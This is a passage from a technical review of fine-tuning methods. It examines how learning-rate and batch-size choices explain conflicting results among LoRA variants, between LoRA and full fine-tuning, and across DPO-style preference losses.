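PiSSA initializes LoRA's two matrices from the r strongest components and MiLoRA from the r weakest. In both, each column of B starts as √σᵢ uᵢ and each row of A as √σᵢ vᵢᵀ. Meng and colleagues argue that training the strongest components resembles full fine-tuning and converges faster because they contain the matrix's most essential directions. Wang and colleagues argue that the strongest components hold important pretrained knowledge and should stay frozen, while the weakest hold noise and rare information and so have room for new learning.

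The same training step in A and B also moves the model farther under PiSSA than under MiLoRA, because the change in BA grows with the starting entries of A and B, which are proportional to √σ. If PiSSA's singular values are 100 times as large as MiLoRA's, the product moves about 10 times as far. PiSSA should therefore need a lower learning rate. In Lee and colleagues' ten-method comparison, MiLoRA's best learning rate for mathematics on Llama-2-7B at rank 128 was 1.8 times PiSSA's at batch size 16 and 3.2 times PiSSA's at batch size 128.

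### The original settings

Meng and colleagues took their settings from Alpaca, an early instruction-following version of Llama. They used a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. Lee and colleagues later found that the best learning rate at this batch size was ten times as high for PiSSA and about thirty times as high for LoRA.

Over one epoch, the learning rates of all updates add up to only about 0.008, which roughly limits how far any weight can move. At LoRA's best rate, the sum is about 0.25. Meng and colleagues also trained for three epochs on all 395,000 examples to make sure training had converged, and PiSSA still reached a lower loss than LoRA. But at the same learning rate, the sum for this longer run is only about 0.09, so LoRA may still have been undertrained.

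Wang and colleagues copied their settings from LLM-Adapters, an earlier comparison of fine-tuning methods, and did not tune them for any method. These settings use smaller batches and a higher learning rate than PiSSA's. Wang and colleagues suspected that PiSSA's lead came from its settings, so they ran all three methods under both sets, with 100,000 examples, one epoch and rank 128. The table gives the GSM8K accuracies.

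| Settings | LoRA | PiSSA | MiLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the PiSSA paper | 41.5% | 51.3% | 40.0% |
| From the MiLoRA paper | 56.6% | 51.3% | 58.6% |

Each variant outscores the other under its own developers' settings. The first row's scores for LoRA and PiSSA are within two points of those Meng and colleagues reported, so their measurements were sound. Switching to MiLoRA's settings raised LoRA's score by 15 points and MiLoRA's by 19 but left PiSSA's unchanged. Wang and colleagues concluded that PiSSA's settings make most methods learn too slowly. But their own comparison also uses a single learning rate for methods that need different ones. PiSSA's unchanged score is consistent with a best learning rate between the two that were used.

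The two setups differ in other ways too. Lee and colleagues note that the MiLoRA experiments used linear learning-rate decay, a fixed warmup of 100 steps, and dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network during training. The MiLoRA experiments also used a scaling factor of 2 for plain LoRA but 1 for PiSSA and MiLoRA. The ranks also suited each design, since the main mathematics results used 128 for PiSSA, which does relatively well at high ranks, and 64 for MiLoRA.

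The learning rate also complicates the evidence for MiLoRA's explanation. Wang and colleagues measured how far each model's predictions on ordinary text had moved from the original model's after mathematics training. This forgetting loss was 2.54 for MiLoRA, 3.24 for LoRA and 6.07 for PiSSA. A learning rate that was too high for PiSSA could have caused much of the difference. However, in the one query matrix they examined in detail, PiSSA's weights had changed less than LoRA's (56 compared with 68, by a standard measure of size). This gives some support to the idea that changes to the strongest components do more damage.

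### Batch size or learning rate

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Beware of the Batch Size*, trace the contradiction to one overlooked factor, batch size. (They are a different team from Lee and colleagues.) They trained Llama-2-7B at rank 128 on 100,000 MetaMathQA examples for one epoch and tested it on GSM8K. They swept learning rates between 1 × 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻³ at every batch size and averaged the main results over three seeds.

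In Lee and Lee's experiments, PiSSA did better than MiLoRA with large batches and worse with small ones, which matches the settings in the two original papers. Batch size alone changed accuracy by more than 10 points. At its best batch size, plain LoRA beat both variants. Lee and Lee present these results as curves without exact values, so the size of LoRA's lead is hard to judge.

Lee and colleagues give exact values for the same model, rank and amount of data, at batch sizes 16 and 128. Each score below is the average of GSM8K and MATH from a single run.

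| Batch size | Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA | MiLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 29.2% | 33.4% | 28.2% |
| 16 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 35.1% | 27.9% | 34.7% |
| 16 | best for each method | 35.9% | 35.8% | 36.0% |
| 128 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 22.7% | 29.8% | 22.1% |
| 128 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 35.7% | 31.6% | 35.2% |
| 128 | best for each method | 35.7% | 35.3% | 35.2% |

Lee and Lee found that when each method used its best learning rate, MiLoRA led PiSSA by 0.2 points at batch size 16 and trailed it by 0.1 at 128. These differences are far too small to show a real difference between the methods with one run per setting. The pattern also depends on rank. At rank 8, MiLoRA led on mathematics at both batch sizes, by 1.3 and 1.7 points, but the two were about level on code.

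The large reversals come from the learning rate. At batch size 16, PiSSA leads MiLoRA by 5.1 points at the low rate and trails it by 6.8 at the higher one. The ranking also reverses at batch size 128. So the two papers could reach opposite results without a difference in batch size.

Larger batches worsened the effect of PiSSA's low learning rate. At 2 × 10⁻⁵, going from 16 to 128 examples per batch lowers LoRA's score by 6.5 points, MiLoRA's by 6.1 and PiSSA's by 3.5. With tuned learning rates, the same change lowers each score by less than one point. Comparing batch sizes at a fixed learning rate therefore mostly measures how badly that rate fits each batch size.

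A scaling rule cannot fully replace a learning-rate sweep at each batch size. In a check with one seed, Lee and Lee found that LoRA's best learning rate rose with the batch size and then fell. Under both the proportional and square-root rules, the rate keeps rising, so they would give rates that are too high for very large batches.

### Fewer updates in one epoch

Larger batches also mean fewer updates in one epoch, about 195 at batch size 512 compared with 6,250 at 16. Lower accuracy with large batches could therefore come from too little training, even at the best learning rate.

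As a control, Lee and Lee trained for 200 updates at every batch size. With the number of updates fixed, larger batches gave better results until accuracy stopped improving. They concluded that the drop in the one-epoch runs was partly due to too few updates.

The control cannot show how large that part is, because it also changes the number of examples processed. In 200 updates, a model trains on 3,200 examples at batch size 16 and 102,400 at batch size 512. No experiment can vary the batch size while keeping both the updates and the examples processed constant. Repeating the data for 32 epochs at batch size 512 would come closer, since it gives about as many updates as one epoch at batch size 16 and uses the same distinct examples, but it takes roughly 32 times as much computation. For someone training for one epoch on a fixed dataset, very large batches give worse results whatever the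 cause.

The number of updates also affects warmup, which most training programs set as a percentage of the run. Lee and Lee therefore left warmup out of all their main experiments. In a check with one seed, omitting warmup slightly improved accuracy at most batch sizes, but omitting learning-rate decay lowered accuracy by about 5 points. The second result conflicts with that of Pareja and colleagues, who found that neither warmup nor decay mattered in full fine-tuning.

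### Nearly flat up to 128, lower from 256

An effect of more than 10 points seems hard to reconcile with the Gemma-3-1B results, where LoRA's tuned accuracy stayed between 20.0% and 20.5% at batch sizes from 16 to 128 and fell only at batch sizes of 256 and above.

The difference most likely comes from the range of batch sizes. Lee and Lee went up to at least 512, well into the range where Gemma's accuracy also falls. The choice of model does not explain the difference, because Llama-2-7B's accuracy was also nearly flat between batch sizes of 16 and 128 when Lee and colleagues tuned the learning rate. The amount of data does not explain it either, since both teams used 100,000 MetaMathQA examples.

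This explanation is not fully confirmed, because Lee and colleagues did not test Llama above 128. The effect sizes are also not directly comparable, because Lee and Lee report only GSM8K, while the other scores include the harder MATH benchmark, where all scores are lower and have less room to fall.

Lee and Lee repeated their experiment with 25,000 to 200,000 examples and found that the decline begins at a larger batch size when the dataset is larger. They suggest that gradient noise matters less when there is more data. The number of updates may be a simpler explanation, since 25,000 examples at batch size 128 give the same 195 updates per epoch as 100,000 examples at 512. If so, the batch size at which the decline begins should grow roughly in proportion to the dataset, and a batch size of 128 could be too large for 10,000 examples because it would give only 78 updates per epoch.

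### Finding the batch size with a smaller model

Searching over both batch size and learning rate takes a lot of compute, because each batch size needs its own learning-rate sweep. Lee and Lee propose searching on a smaller model with a low LoRA rank but the full dataset, then using the best batch size for the larger model.

They base this on three sets of experiments, averaged over three seeds. Accuracy varied with batch size in a similar way at ranks from 32 to 256, and in both Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B. Only dataset size clearly changed this pattern, so a search on a small sample of the data would tend to select batch sizes that are too small.

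The evidence supports a modest version of the method. The two models belong to the same family and differ less than twofold in size, so replacing the larger with the smaller saves only about half the computation. Much greater savings would require a model of perhaps 1 billion weights. Gemma's decline from 256 upward suggests that a model that small might give useful guidance, but Lee and Lee did not test one. They also tested only mathematics, and acknowledge that results may differ for code or instruction following.

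With 100,000 examples, accuracy hardly changes between batch sizes of 16 and 128, so the search is mainly useful for finding the largest batch that doesn't reduce accuracy. Large batches can make better use of the hardware and shorten training. The learning rate still needs a separate sweep on the larger model at the intended rank, because LoRA's best learning rate changes with rank even where the best batch size does not.

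## LoRA against full fine-tuning

When each method was tuned separately, plain LoRA matched most of its variants, but those comparisons did not include full fine-tuning, the method LoRA was designed to replace. Full fine-tuning can make every change to the weights that LoRA can, and many more. LoRA's developers nevertheless reported in 2021 that LoRA did as well, on tasks that are mostly easy for today's models. Later comparisons on harder tasks gave mixed results.

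### LoRA's deficit on code and mathematics

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama-2-7B in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. In one set of experiments, they continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens (word fragments) of Python code or mathematical web pages. In the other, they trained on questions and answers, using 73 million tokens for code and 103 million for mathematics. The table gives the best scores across all training lengths, on HumanEval for code and GSM8K for mathematics.

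| Training | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining, code | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Continued pretraining, mathematics | 20.3% | 29.3% |
| Questions and answers, code | 49.8% | 49.7% |
| Questions and answers, mathematics | 63.4% | 64.2% |

LoRA did worse at lower ranks. After four epochs on the code questions, it scored 35.8% at rank 16 and 41.7% at rank 64, while full fine-tuning scored 47.0%. LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning, though *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning also forgets less when the learning rate is lower.

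Biderman and colleagues considered a learning-rate sweep for each method crucial, and the sweeps they published are two-epoch runs on the question sets. LoRA's best rate in those sweeps was 5 × 10⁻⁴ for code, 10 times the best rate for full fine-tuning, and 2 × 10⁻⁴ for mathematics, 20 times the best rate for full fine-tuning. The main experiments used smaller ratios of LoRA's rate to the full fine-tuning rate, partly because training at rank 256 became unstable. At that rank, LoRA's rate on the mathematics questions was 5 times the full fine-tuning rate. In continued pretraining it was 4 times as high for mathematics, and for code the two methods used the same rate. The two large gaps in the table come from runs with these small ratios, so it is unclear how much of each gap is due to the learning rate.

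### A sweep for every rank

John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines swept the learning rate for every condition in *LoRA Without Regret*. They used Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with LoRA ranks from 1 to 512, and kept the learning rate constant during each run. For supervised fine-tuning, they trained for one epoch on Tulu3, an instruction-following dataset, and on part of OpenThoughts3, a reasoning dataset. They compared these runs by log loss, which is less noisy than benchmark scores.

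High-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning had nearly the same learning curve. Lower ranks followed it at first, but the lower the rank, the earlier they fell behind. On a model with 1 billion weights, high-rank LoRA did slightly better than full fine-tuning on one dataset and slightly worse on the other. Each curve shows the lowest loss that any learning rate had reached by that point in training, so it may combine several runs. This treats the methods equally but makes each look a little better than a single run would.

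LoRA's best learning rate was about 10 times that of full fine-tuning. To see whether this holds across models, Thinking Machines swept both methods on 14 Llama and Qwen models and fitted a formula of the form

η = C · M · (2000/n)ᵖ

where n is the model's width (the number of values that represent each token inside it), C is a constant, and M is 1 for full fine-tuning. The fit gave M = 9.8 for LoRA. The exponent p differed between Llama and Qwen, but within each family it was the same for both methods, so the ratio did not change with width.

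Reusing a learning rate from full fine-tuning makes LoRA look worse than it is. For example, when Lee and colleagues tuned plain LoRA on Llama-2-7B, it gained 13 points over its score at the starting rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, which came from full fine-tuning.

Thinking Machines also swept learning rates in reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own answers and is rewarded for correct ones. They sampled several answers to each problem and subtracted the group's average reward, as in GRPO. With Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and MATH, LoRA reached the same peak reward as full fine-tuning even at rank 1, and it did well over a wider range of learning rates. The best learning rates for the two methods again differed by a factor of about 10. A larger experiment with Qwen3-8B on the harder DeepMath problems gave almost identical learning curves for full fine-tuning and every LoRA rank, each at its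 best rate. Reinforcement learning is noisy enough to hide small differences, so these results rule out only a large disadvantage for LoRA.

Thinking Machines had expected this result, because a correct-or-incorrect reward carries at most about one bit of information per answer. Training on 10,000 MATH problems with 32 answers each supplies at most 320,000 bits. Rank-1 LoRA trains about 3 million weights in Llama-3.1-8B, far more than it needs to store that information.

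### Why rank hardly changes the best learning rate

LoRA adds (α/r)BA to each adapted weight matrix. The product BA is a sum of r pieces, one for each column bᵢ of B and the matching row aᵢ of A:

BA = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + bᵣaᵣ

Each aᵢ starts with random values and each bᵢ with zeros, whatever the rank. The loss depends only on the sum of the pieces, so its gradient with respect to each piece is the same. At the first update, Adam moves every entry of bᵢ by about η, so each piece changes by the same average amount in a rank-4 run as in a rank-256 run. The sum of the r pieces is multiplied by 1/r, so the expected change in the model does not depend on rank.

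The early learning curves for different ranks were so similar that Thinking Machines worried a bug was making the program ignore the rank. The argument covers only the start of training, and the curves later separate. But even in the full runs, the best learning rate changed by less than a factor of 2 between rank 4 and rank 512.

The result also requires α to stay the same as the rank changes. Biderman and colleagues set α to twice the rank, which cancels the factor 1/r, and had to lower the learning rate at rank 256 to avoid sudden jumps in the loss. Lee and colleagues also kept the multiplier α/r constant, and LoRA's best learning rate on Gemma fell as the rank rose.

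### Four settings that reduce to two

LoRA has four settings that affect how fast it learns: the scaling factor α, the separate learning rates of matrices A and B, and the size of A's random starting values. Most programs use one learning rate for both matrices. Thinking Machines showed that under Adam, only two combinations of the four settings matter, if we ignore the tiny constant Adam uses to avoid dividing by zero.

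Doubling A's starting values and both learning rates gives the same model weights after every update if α is divided by 4. Adam's steps do not depend on the overall size of the gradient, so every entry of A and B is twice as large throughout training. BA is therefore four times as large, which the smaller α cancels exactly. For example, a run with α = 32 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ is equivalent to one with α = 8, a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and doubled starting values. More generally, multiplying A's starting values and learning rate by p, and B's learning rate by q, has no effect on the model's weights if α is divided by pq.

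The two combinations that remain unchanged are

- α × (A's starting size) × (B's learning rate), which sets how fast the model changes at first
- (A's starting size) ÷ (A's learning rate), which sets how many updates A needs to move far from its starting values

A's learning rate doesn't appear in the first combination because changing A has no effect while B is zero. So a reported LoRA learning rate is ambiguous without α and the starting values.

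LoRA+, the variant that gives B a higher learning rate than A, changes the second combination. Hayou, Ghosh and Yu (2024) derived it in *LoRA+* by analysing training as the model's width n grows. An update to A changes the layer's output through n input values, whose effects add up, while an update to B acts through only r values. For both matrices to contribute at any width, A's learning rate must shrink as 1/n while B's stays constant, which a shared rate cannot do. The theory does not give the exact ratio between the two rates, so LoRA+ fixes a ratio and tunes a single learning rate, which takes the same amount of tuning as plain LoRA.

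Hayou and colleagues reported that LoRA+ improved accuracy by 1–2% and made training up to twice as fast. Their evidence is better than a fixed-setting comparison because, for the small models RoBERTa and GPT-2, they searched over a grid of learning rates for A and B and compared the best pair overall with the best nearly equal pair. The best pairs had a much higher rate for B, and the benefit was larger on harder classification tasks. In He and colleagues' tuned comparison on mathematics with a larger model, LoRA+ answered only one more GSM8K question correctly than plain LoRA. Thinking Machines also could not improve on the standard settings.

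Results for α also conflict. Biderman and colleagues tested combinations of α and learning rate for LoRA at rank 256 on code, and α = 512 did much better than 32 or 256 at every learning rate. Thinking Machines found no improvement over α = 32. Raising α while lowering the learning rates of A and B makes A change more slowly relative to its starting size, which tuning the learning rate alone cannot reproduce. The benefit may depend on the task and the optimizer. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* reports that in GRPO training at rank 64, a larger α improved results, while a higher learning rate often made them worse.

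### The growth of B as a hidden schedule

LoRA's effective learning rate rises as B grows from zero, which acts as an implicit warmup. The standard starting values indicate roughly how long this lasts. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, A's entries start between about −0.016 and 0.016. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, an entry of B needs at least 50 updates to reach 0.016 in magnitude, and more if the updates differ in sign. By the end of the full runs on Tulu3 and OpenThoughts3, B had a larger spectral norm (the most a matrix can stretch an input) than A.

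A larger share of a short run's updates falls in this slow phase. Thinking Machines informally estimates that the best LoRA learning rate is about 15 times the full fine-tuning rate for runs of under roughly 100 updates, falling toward 10 times for longer runs.

### Theories of the tenfold ratio

Thinking Machines could not adequately explain why LoRA's best learning rate was about 10 times that of full fine-tuning. They tried to derive the ratio by reasoning that if LoRA's best learning rate is the same at every rank, it should also hold at full rank, where LoRA can be compared directly with full fine-tuning. This gives a ratio of n/(2α), where n is the model's width and α is LoRA's scaling factor. With α = 32, the ratio would be 32 at a width of 2,048 and 64 at 4,096, but the measured ratio was about 10 for both small and large models.

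Five months later, Chen and colleagues published scaling rules that allow a more direct comparison of the two methods. The rules follow from counting how many small changes add up in a layer's output when every trained weight moves by η in the direction that lowers the loss.

In full fine-tuning, each output value is a weighted sum of n inputs. Every weight moves by η in the helpful direction, so the output changes by about ηn. To keep that change constant as n grows, η must shrink as 1/n.

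In standard LoRA, once A's entries have moved by about η, each of the r values that A passes to B has changed by about ηn. B's entries also move by about η in the next step, and B combines the r values into each output, which is then multiplied by s = α/r. The layer's output therefore changes by about η²·s·r·n. This is why the best learning rate falls as 1/√r if s is fixed and does not depend on rank if s is 1/r.

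In the reverse arrangement, with B random, A at zero and s = 1, one step changes the output by about ηn, as in full fine-tuning. The step changes each of the r values that A passes to B by about ηn. B's random entries have a typical size of 1/√r, and the sum of r terms with random signs is about √r times the size of one term, so the two factors cancel. Someone could therefore find a good learning rate with this form of LoRA, which needs fewer resources, and use that rate for full fine-tuning.

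Chen and colleagues tested the theory in supervised training on two language models, a text classifier, an image classifier and a model that handles both images and text. They also tested it in GRPO training of Llama-3.1-8B and on an image generator. Ranks ranged from 1 or 4 to 1,024, and neighboring learning rates differed by a factor of 2. The predicted effect of rank appeared in nearly every sweep. Learning rates found with LoRA also transferred to full fine-tuning for every model except the text classifier, RoBERTa-large. Full fine-tuning of that model worked best at a slightly lower rate, possibly because an extra output layer trained at its own rate. In the GRPO test, full fine-tuning took more than twice as much memory as LoRA at rank 256, so searching for a learning rate with LoRA could be done on cheaper hardware.

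All of these runs used a single seed, and the test was whether results agreed in direction rather than in exact values. The theory also gives only a necessary condition for transfer. The best learning rates for two methods can scale with width in the same way and still differ at any given width.

For the same reason, the theory predicts how the ratio should change but not its value of 10. For standard LoRA, s·r equals α, so the best learning rate is proportional to 1/√(αn), and its ratio to the full fine-tuning rate should grow as √(n/α). Thinking Machines found no growth with width across 14 models, so the theory's prediction about width has weaker support than its prediction about rank.

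If the effect of α holds, the tenfold ratio applies only near α = 32, the value Thinking Machines used. At rank 256, Biderman and colleagues used α = 512, which is 16 times as large. The ratio should be a quarter as large, or about 2.5 (5 if based on the ratio of 20 in their own mathematics sweep). Their ratio of 4 for continued pretraining on mathematics would then be reasonable, so a poor learning rate is unlikely to explain the 9-point gap there. For code, their ratio of 1 was probably too low, though not by a factor of 10. LoRA at rank 16 had α = 32, so it probably ran well below its best learning rate in both continued-pretraining experiments.

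### Losses that remain after tuning

The gaps in continued pretraining more likely arose because the data exceeded LoRA's capacity. Earlier research found that neural networks can store about 2 bits per weight, and text typically contains about 1 bit per token that the model could not already predict. Memorizing a dataset would therefore take roughly half a weight per token, and learning general patterns from it should take less. As a cautious rule of thumb, the *LoRA Primer* from Thinking Machines recommends that LoRA train at least as many weights as there are tokens in the example answers.

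At rank 256 on Llama-2-7B, LoRA trains about 640 million weights. Biderman and colleagues continued pretraining on 20 billion tokens, about 30 times the number of weights, so the rule correctly predicts a gap. The rule is less accurate for the question sets. It predicts that rank 64, with 160 million weights, should be enough for both mathematics and code. At that rank, LoRA nearly matched full fine-tuning on mathematics, at 62.4% compared with 64.2%, but was still 5 points behind on code after four epochs. Thinking Machines found that when the data exceed LoRA's capacity, training becomes less efficient, but the loss does not stop at a fixed floor.

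Large batches can also put LoRA at a disadvantage. On 10,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, LoRA's loss rose more than full fine-tuning's as the batch size grew. At a batch size of 32 the gap was small and shrank during training, but with larger batches it persisted. A higher rank did not help, so capacity cannot be the cause. Thinking Machines suspects that a product of two matrices is harder to optimize than a single matrix. The matrix B may also contribute because it grows slowly and larger batches leave fewer updates per epoch. Both methods reached their lowest loss with small batches, where the gap between them was smallest.

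The third loss comes from adapting too few layers. LoRA's developers recommended adapting only the attention matrices, which let the model combine information from different positions in the text. But most of a model's weights are in its feed-forward (MLP) layers, which process each position separately. Thinking Machines compared the two choices on Llama-3.1-8B, training about as many weights in attention (0.25 billion, at rank 256) as in the feed-forward layers (0.24 billion, at rank 128). Attention-only LoRA did clearly worse, and adapting both was no better than adapting the feed-forward layers alone. They found the same pattern with a small dataset and in reinforcement learning. They tried a range of learning rates for each choice of layers, so better tuning would not remove this difference.

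### Independent tests in 2026

The largest independent test so far supports the claim that the two methods are nearly equal, but not the exact ratio. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained nine Qwen3 and Llama models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights on four datasets from customers of their company, Baseten. Each run used 5,000 examples for one epoch. LoRA had rank 64 and α = 32.

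Full fine-tuning had an equal or lower loss than LoRA in all 72 matched comparisons, so the difference is very unlikely to be chance. But the difference is tiny, with LoRA achieving a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement over the starting model. The average gap shrank from 0.008 nats (the unit of log loss) in the smallest model to 0.003 in the largest, where LoRA gives the correct token about 0.3% less probability on average.

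The best learning rate was about 10⁻³ for LoRA and 3 × 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning, a ratio of 33. Several experimental details may account for the difference from 10. Neighboring rates in the sweep differed about threefold, so the ratio could only come out near 10, 33 or 100. The runs were also short, at 78 to 625 updates, which favors a higher LoRA rate. The learning-rate schedule may matter most, since O'Neill and colleagues used a cosine decay and Thinking Machines used a constant rate. When O'Neill and colleagues repeated some LoRA runs on Qwen3-8B with a constant rate, the two schedules performed about equally at 3 × 10⁻⁴, but the constant one was 0.045 nats worse at 10⁻³. LoRA's best constant rate is therefore probably closer to 3 × 10⁻⁴. They did not repeat the full fine-tuning runs with a constant rate, so the ratio under that schedule is unknown.

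LoRA's best learning rate did not change measurably with model size. Using 10⁻³ in every case raised the loss by less than 0.01 nats compared with tuning each one separately, so this result is more useful than the ratio between the two methods' best rates. The theory of Chen and colleagues predicts that LoRA's best rate should fall by a factor of about 2.2 from the narrowest Qwen3 model to the widest, a change that could easily go undetected when the rates tested are spaced threefold apart. It also predicts a fivefold fall for full fine-tuning, which is harder to reconcile with the gentle decline that O'Neill and colleagues found.

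Their work also includes an example of the opposite mistake. They first ran full fine-tuning on an 80-billion-parameter model at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, 2.6 times the rate their formula recommended. At 4 × 10⁻⁵, full fine-tuning came within 0.003 nats of LoRA. A comparison using only the first rate would have exaggerated LoRA's merits.

With losses this close, the choice between the methods may depend on compute and training time. Thinking Machines calculates that LoRA needs slightly more than two thirds of the arithmetic of full fine-tuning per training pass, because it does not compute gradients for the original weights. The saving shrinks as rank increases. By the same formula, in a layer of width 4,096, LoRA needs about 67% as much arithmetic at rank 16 and 79% at rank 256. Despite needing less arithmetic, LoRA tended to train more slowly than full fine-tuning in standard software, Biderman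 and colleagues found.

Using the right ratio of learning rates is not enough to make a comparison fair. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares the two methods on classifying prompts by safety, with 15 seeds each. LoRA ran at 2 × 10⁻⁴ and full fine-tuning at 2 × 10⁻⁵, a ratio of 10, and full fine-tuning led by 2.1 points. A later sweep showed that the ratio was right but both rates were four times too high. This error had lowered validation accuracy by 3.4 points for LoRA and only 0.2 for full fine-tuning. That 3.2-point difference is larger than the original lead, so the lead may have come entirely from the learning rates.

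Whether LoRA or full fine-tuning tolerates a poor learning rate better seems to depend on the kind of training. In Biderman and colleagues' supervised runs, full fine-tuning reached at least 90% of its best score at two or three learning rates besides the best one, while LoRA did so at none of the others on the grid. LoRA is the more tolerant method when a model trains on its own outputs. Thinking Machines found that it had a wider range of good rates in reinforcement learning. *A Shared Learning Rate Is Not a Neutral Control* (2026) reports a similar pattern for on-policy distillation, in which a larger model grades each token that a smaller one writes. With feedback on every token, the learning rate made no detectable difference with LoRA but changed accuracy by 20 points with full fine-tuning.

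Some gaps remain after both methods are tuned. For image classifiers, *LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity* (2026) reports that separate learning rates narrowed LoRA's deficit without closing it. Full fine-tuning did better with every seed, even when LoRA's rank was three times the width of the matrix. At that rank, LoRA trains about six times as many weights as a square matrix contains, so the gap cannot be due to a lack of capacity. This supports Thinking Machines' suspicion that the product of two matrices is harder to optimize than a single matrix. The models were small and trained for 40 epochs, so the result may not apply to short runs on large language models.

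In reinforcement learning, one attempt to reproduce Thinking Machines' result succeeded and one failed. Hugging Face succeeded with SmolLM3-3B, where LoRA at rank 1 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ had the same reward curve over 500 updates as full fine-tuning at 10⁻⁶. The comparison used only one learning rate for each method, so it shows that LoRA can match full fine-tuning at ten times the learning rate, but not that either method was at its best.

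*Structure Over Scale* (2026) reports that high-rank LoRA collapsed in GRPO training that started directly from a base model and made a fixed number of passes through the data. Training with a constant learning rate, which had been stable for Thinking Machines, also collapsed at a batch size of 64, and larger batches alone did not prevent high-rank LoRA from collapsing. The paper attributes the conflict with Thinking Machines' results to the combination of batch size, number of updates, schedule and training procedure, not to a rank above which LoRA always fails. Thinking Machines' settings may therefore need retuning in a different reinforcement learning setup, even when the ratio between the LoRA and full fine-tuning learning rates is right.

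## DPO and its rival preference losses

Preference-optimization methods usually train the same weights on the same data and differ in the loss, whereas LoRA variants mostly change which weights are trained and how they are initialized. Each training example is a pair of answers to one prompt, with the better one labeled. The standard loss is DPO (direct preference optimization), and developers of newer losses often report that theirs outperform it. Most of these losses contain a constant, β, that interacts with the learning rate, so a fair comparison requires tuning both.

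Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training that the DPO paper came out in May 2023, but that people took until about the fall to find the data and settings that made it work.

### How DPO turns preferences into a loss

DPO replaced a longer procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a separate reward model to score answers, then use an algorithm such as PPO to raise the language model's average score. A penalty keeps the model close to a reference model, usually a copy of the model saved after SFT. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the answers the model writes, where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model give to an answer.

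Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, show how DPO follows from this objective. For a reward r, the model that best balances reward and penalty gives each answer y the probability

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities for one prompt add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

Z is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it. But the usual model of preferences, the Bradley–Terry model, needs only the difference between two rewards. It puts the probability that people prefer one answer to another at σ(difference), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. Z is the same for both answers and cancels. The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of this probability:

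loss = −log σ(β(s₊ − s₋)), with s = log(π/π_ref)

The score s₊ measures how much more probable the preferred answer has become since training began, and s₋ measures the same for the rejected answer. Both start at zero. The loss depends only on the margin between them, so it can fall even while the preferred answer becomes less probable, as long as s₋ falls faster than s₊.

### What β does and what the learning rate does

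If m is the margin s₊ − s₋, the slope of the loss with respect to m is −β · σ(−βm). The factor σ(−βm) is ½ at the start of training and shrinks as the margin grows, so a pair affects training less once the model separates its two answers well. The factor falls to 0.1 at a margin of 22 when β = 0.1, and at a margin of about 730 when β = 0.003. These margins are differences in log probability summed over a whole answer, which may have hundreds of tokens. A small β therefore lets the model move much farther from the reference before the pairs have little effect on training.

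β also scales the DPO gradient, but Adam largely cancels that scaling. With Adam, the learning rate sets how fast the model starts to move, and β sets how far it moves before the gradient fades. In a short run with a very small β, the model may never reach that point, so only the learning rate matters. With a large β, a higher learning rate mostly gets the model to the same place sooner.

Raising the learning rate and lowering β both let the model move farther from the reference model, so the learning rate divided by β is a useful summary. Consistent with this, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, found that raising β reduced the KL divergence from the reference model, especially for DPO. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, plotted answer quality against this ratio, and for each loss the curves for models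 with 3 and 8 billion weights had similar shapes. Two runs with the same ratio can still produce different models.

### Eight losses described by two properties

Gorbatovski and colleagues sort DPO and seven rival methods by the score each method uses and by whether its loss compares the two answers (pairwise) or evaluates each separately (pointwise). In the formulas below, s₊ and s₋ are the preferred and rejected answers' scores, whichever score the method uses.

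| Method | Score s | Type | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(π/π_ref) | pairwise | −log σ(β(s₊ − s₋)) |
| IPO | log(π/π_ref) | pairwise | (s₊ − s₋ − 1/(2β))² |
| SimPO | log π per token | pairwise | −log σ(β(s₊ − s₋) − γ) |
| ORPO | log(π/(1 − π)) | pairwise | −log σ(β(s₊ − s₋)) |
| ASFT | log(π/(1 − π)) | pointwise | −log σ(βs₊) − log σ(−βs₋) |
| NCA | log(π/π_ref) | pointwise | −log σ(βs₊) − ½ log σ(−βs₊) − ½ log σ(−βs₋) |
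| Cal-DPO | log(π/π_ref) | pointwise | −log σ(s₊ − s₋) + (s₊ − 1/(2β))² + (s₋ + 1/(2β))² |
| APO-Zero | log(π/π_ref) | pointwise | −σ(βs₊) + σ(βs₋) |

IPO trains toward a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one. SimPO drops the reference model, uses the average log probability per token, and adds a required margin γ. Meng and colleagues argue that this average is closer to what guides a model when it generates text. In their DPO runs, average log probability reversed the order of nearly half of the training pairs that DPO's score ranked correctly. ORPO and ASFT use the odds of an answer, also adjusted for length. With β = 1, the ASFT loss is −log π₊ − log(1 − π₋), so minimizing it raises the probability of good answers and lowers that of bad ones.

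Cal-DPO falls between the two types because its loss combines a comparison of the two answers with squared terms that pull their scores toward target values. But at β = 0.0003, its best setting on the 8-billion-weight model, the targets are about +1,667 and −1,667, and the comparison hardly matters.

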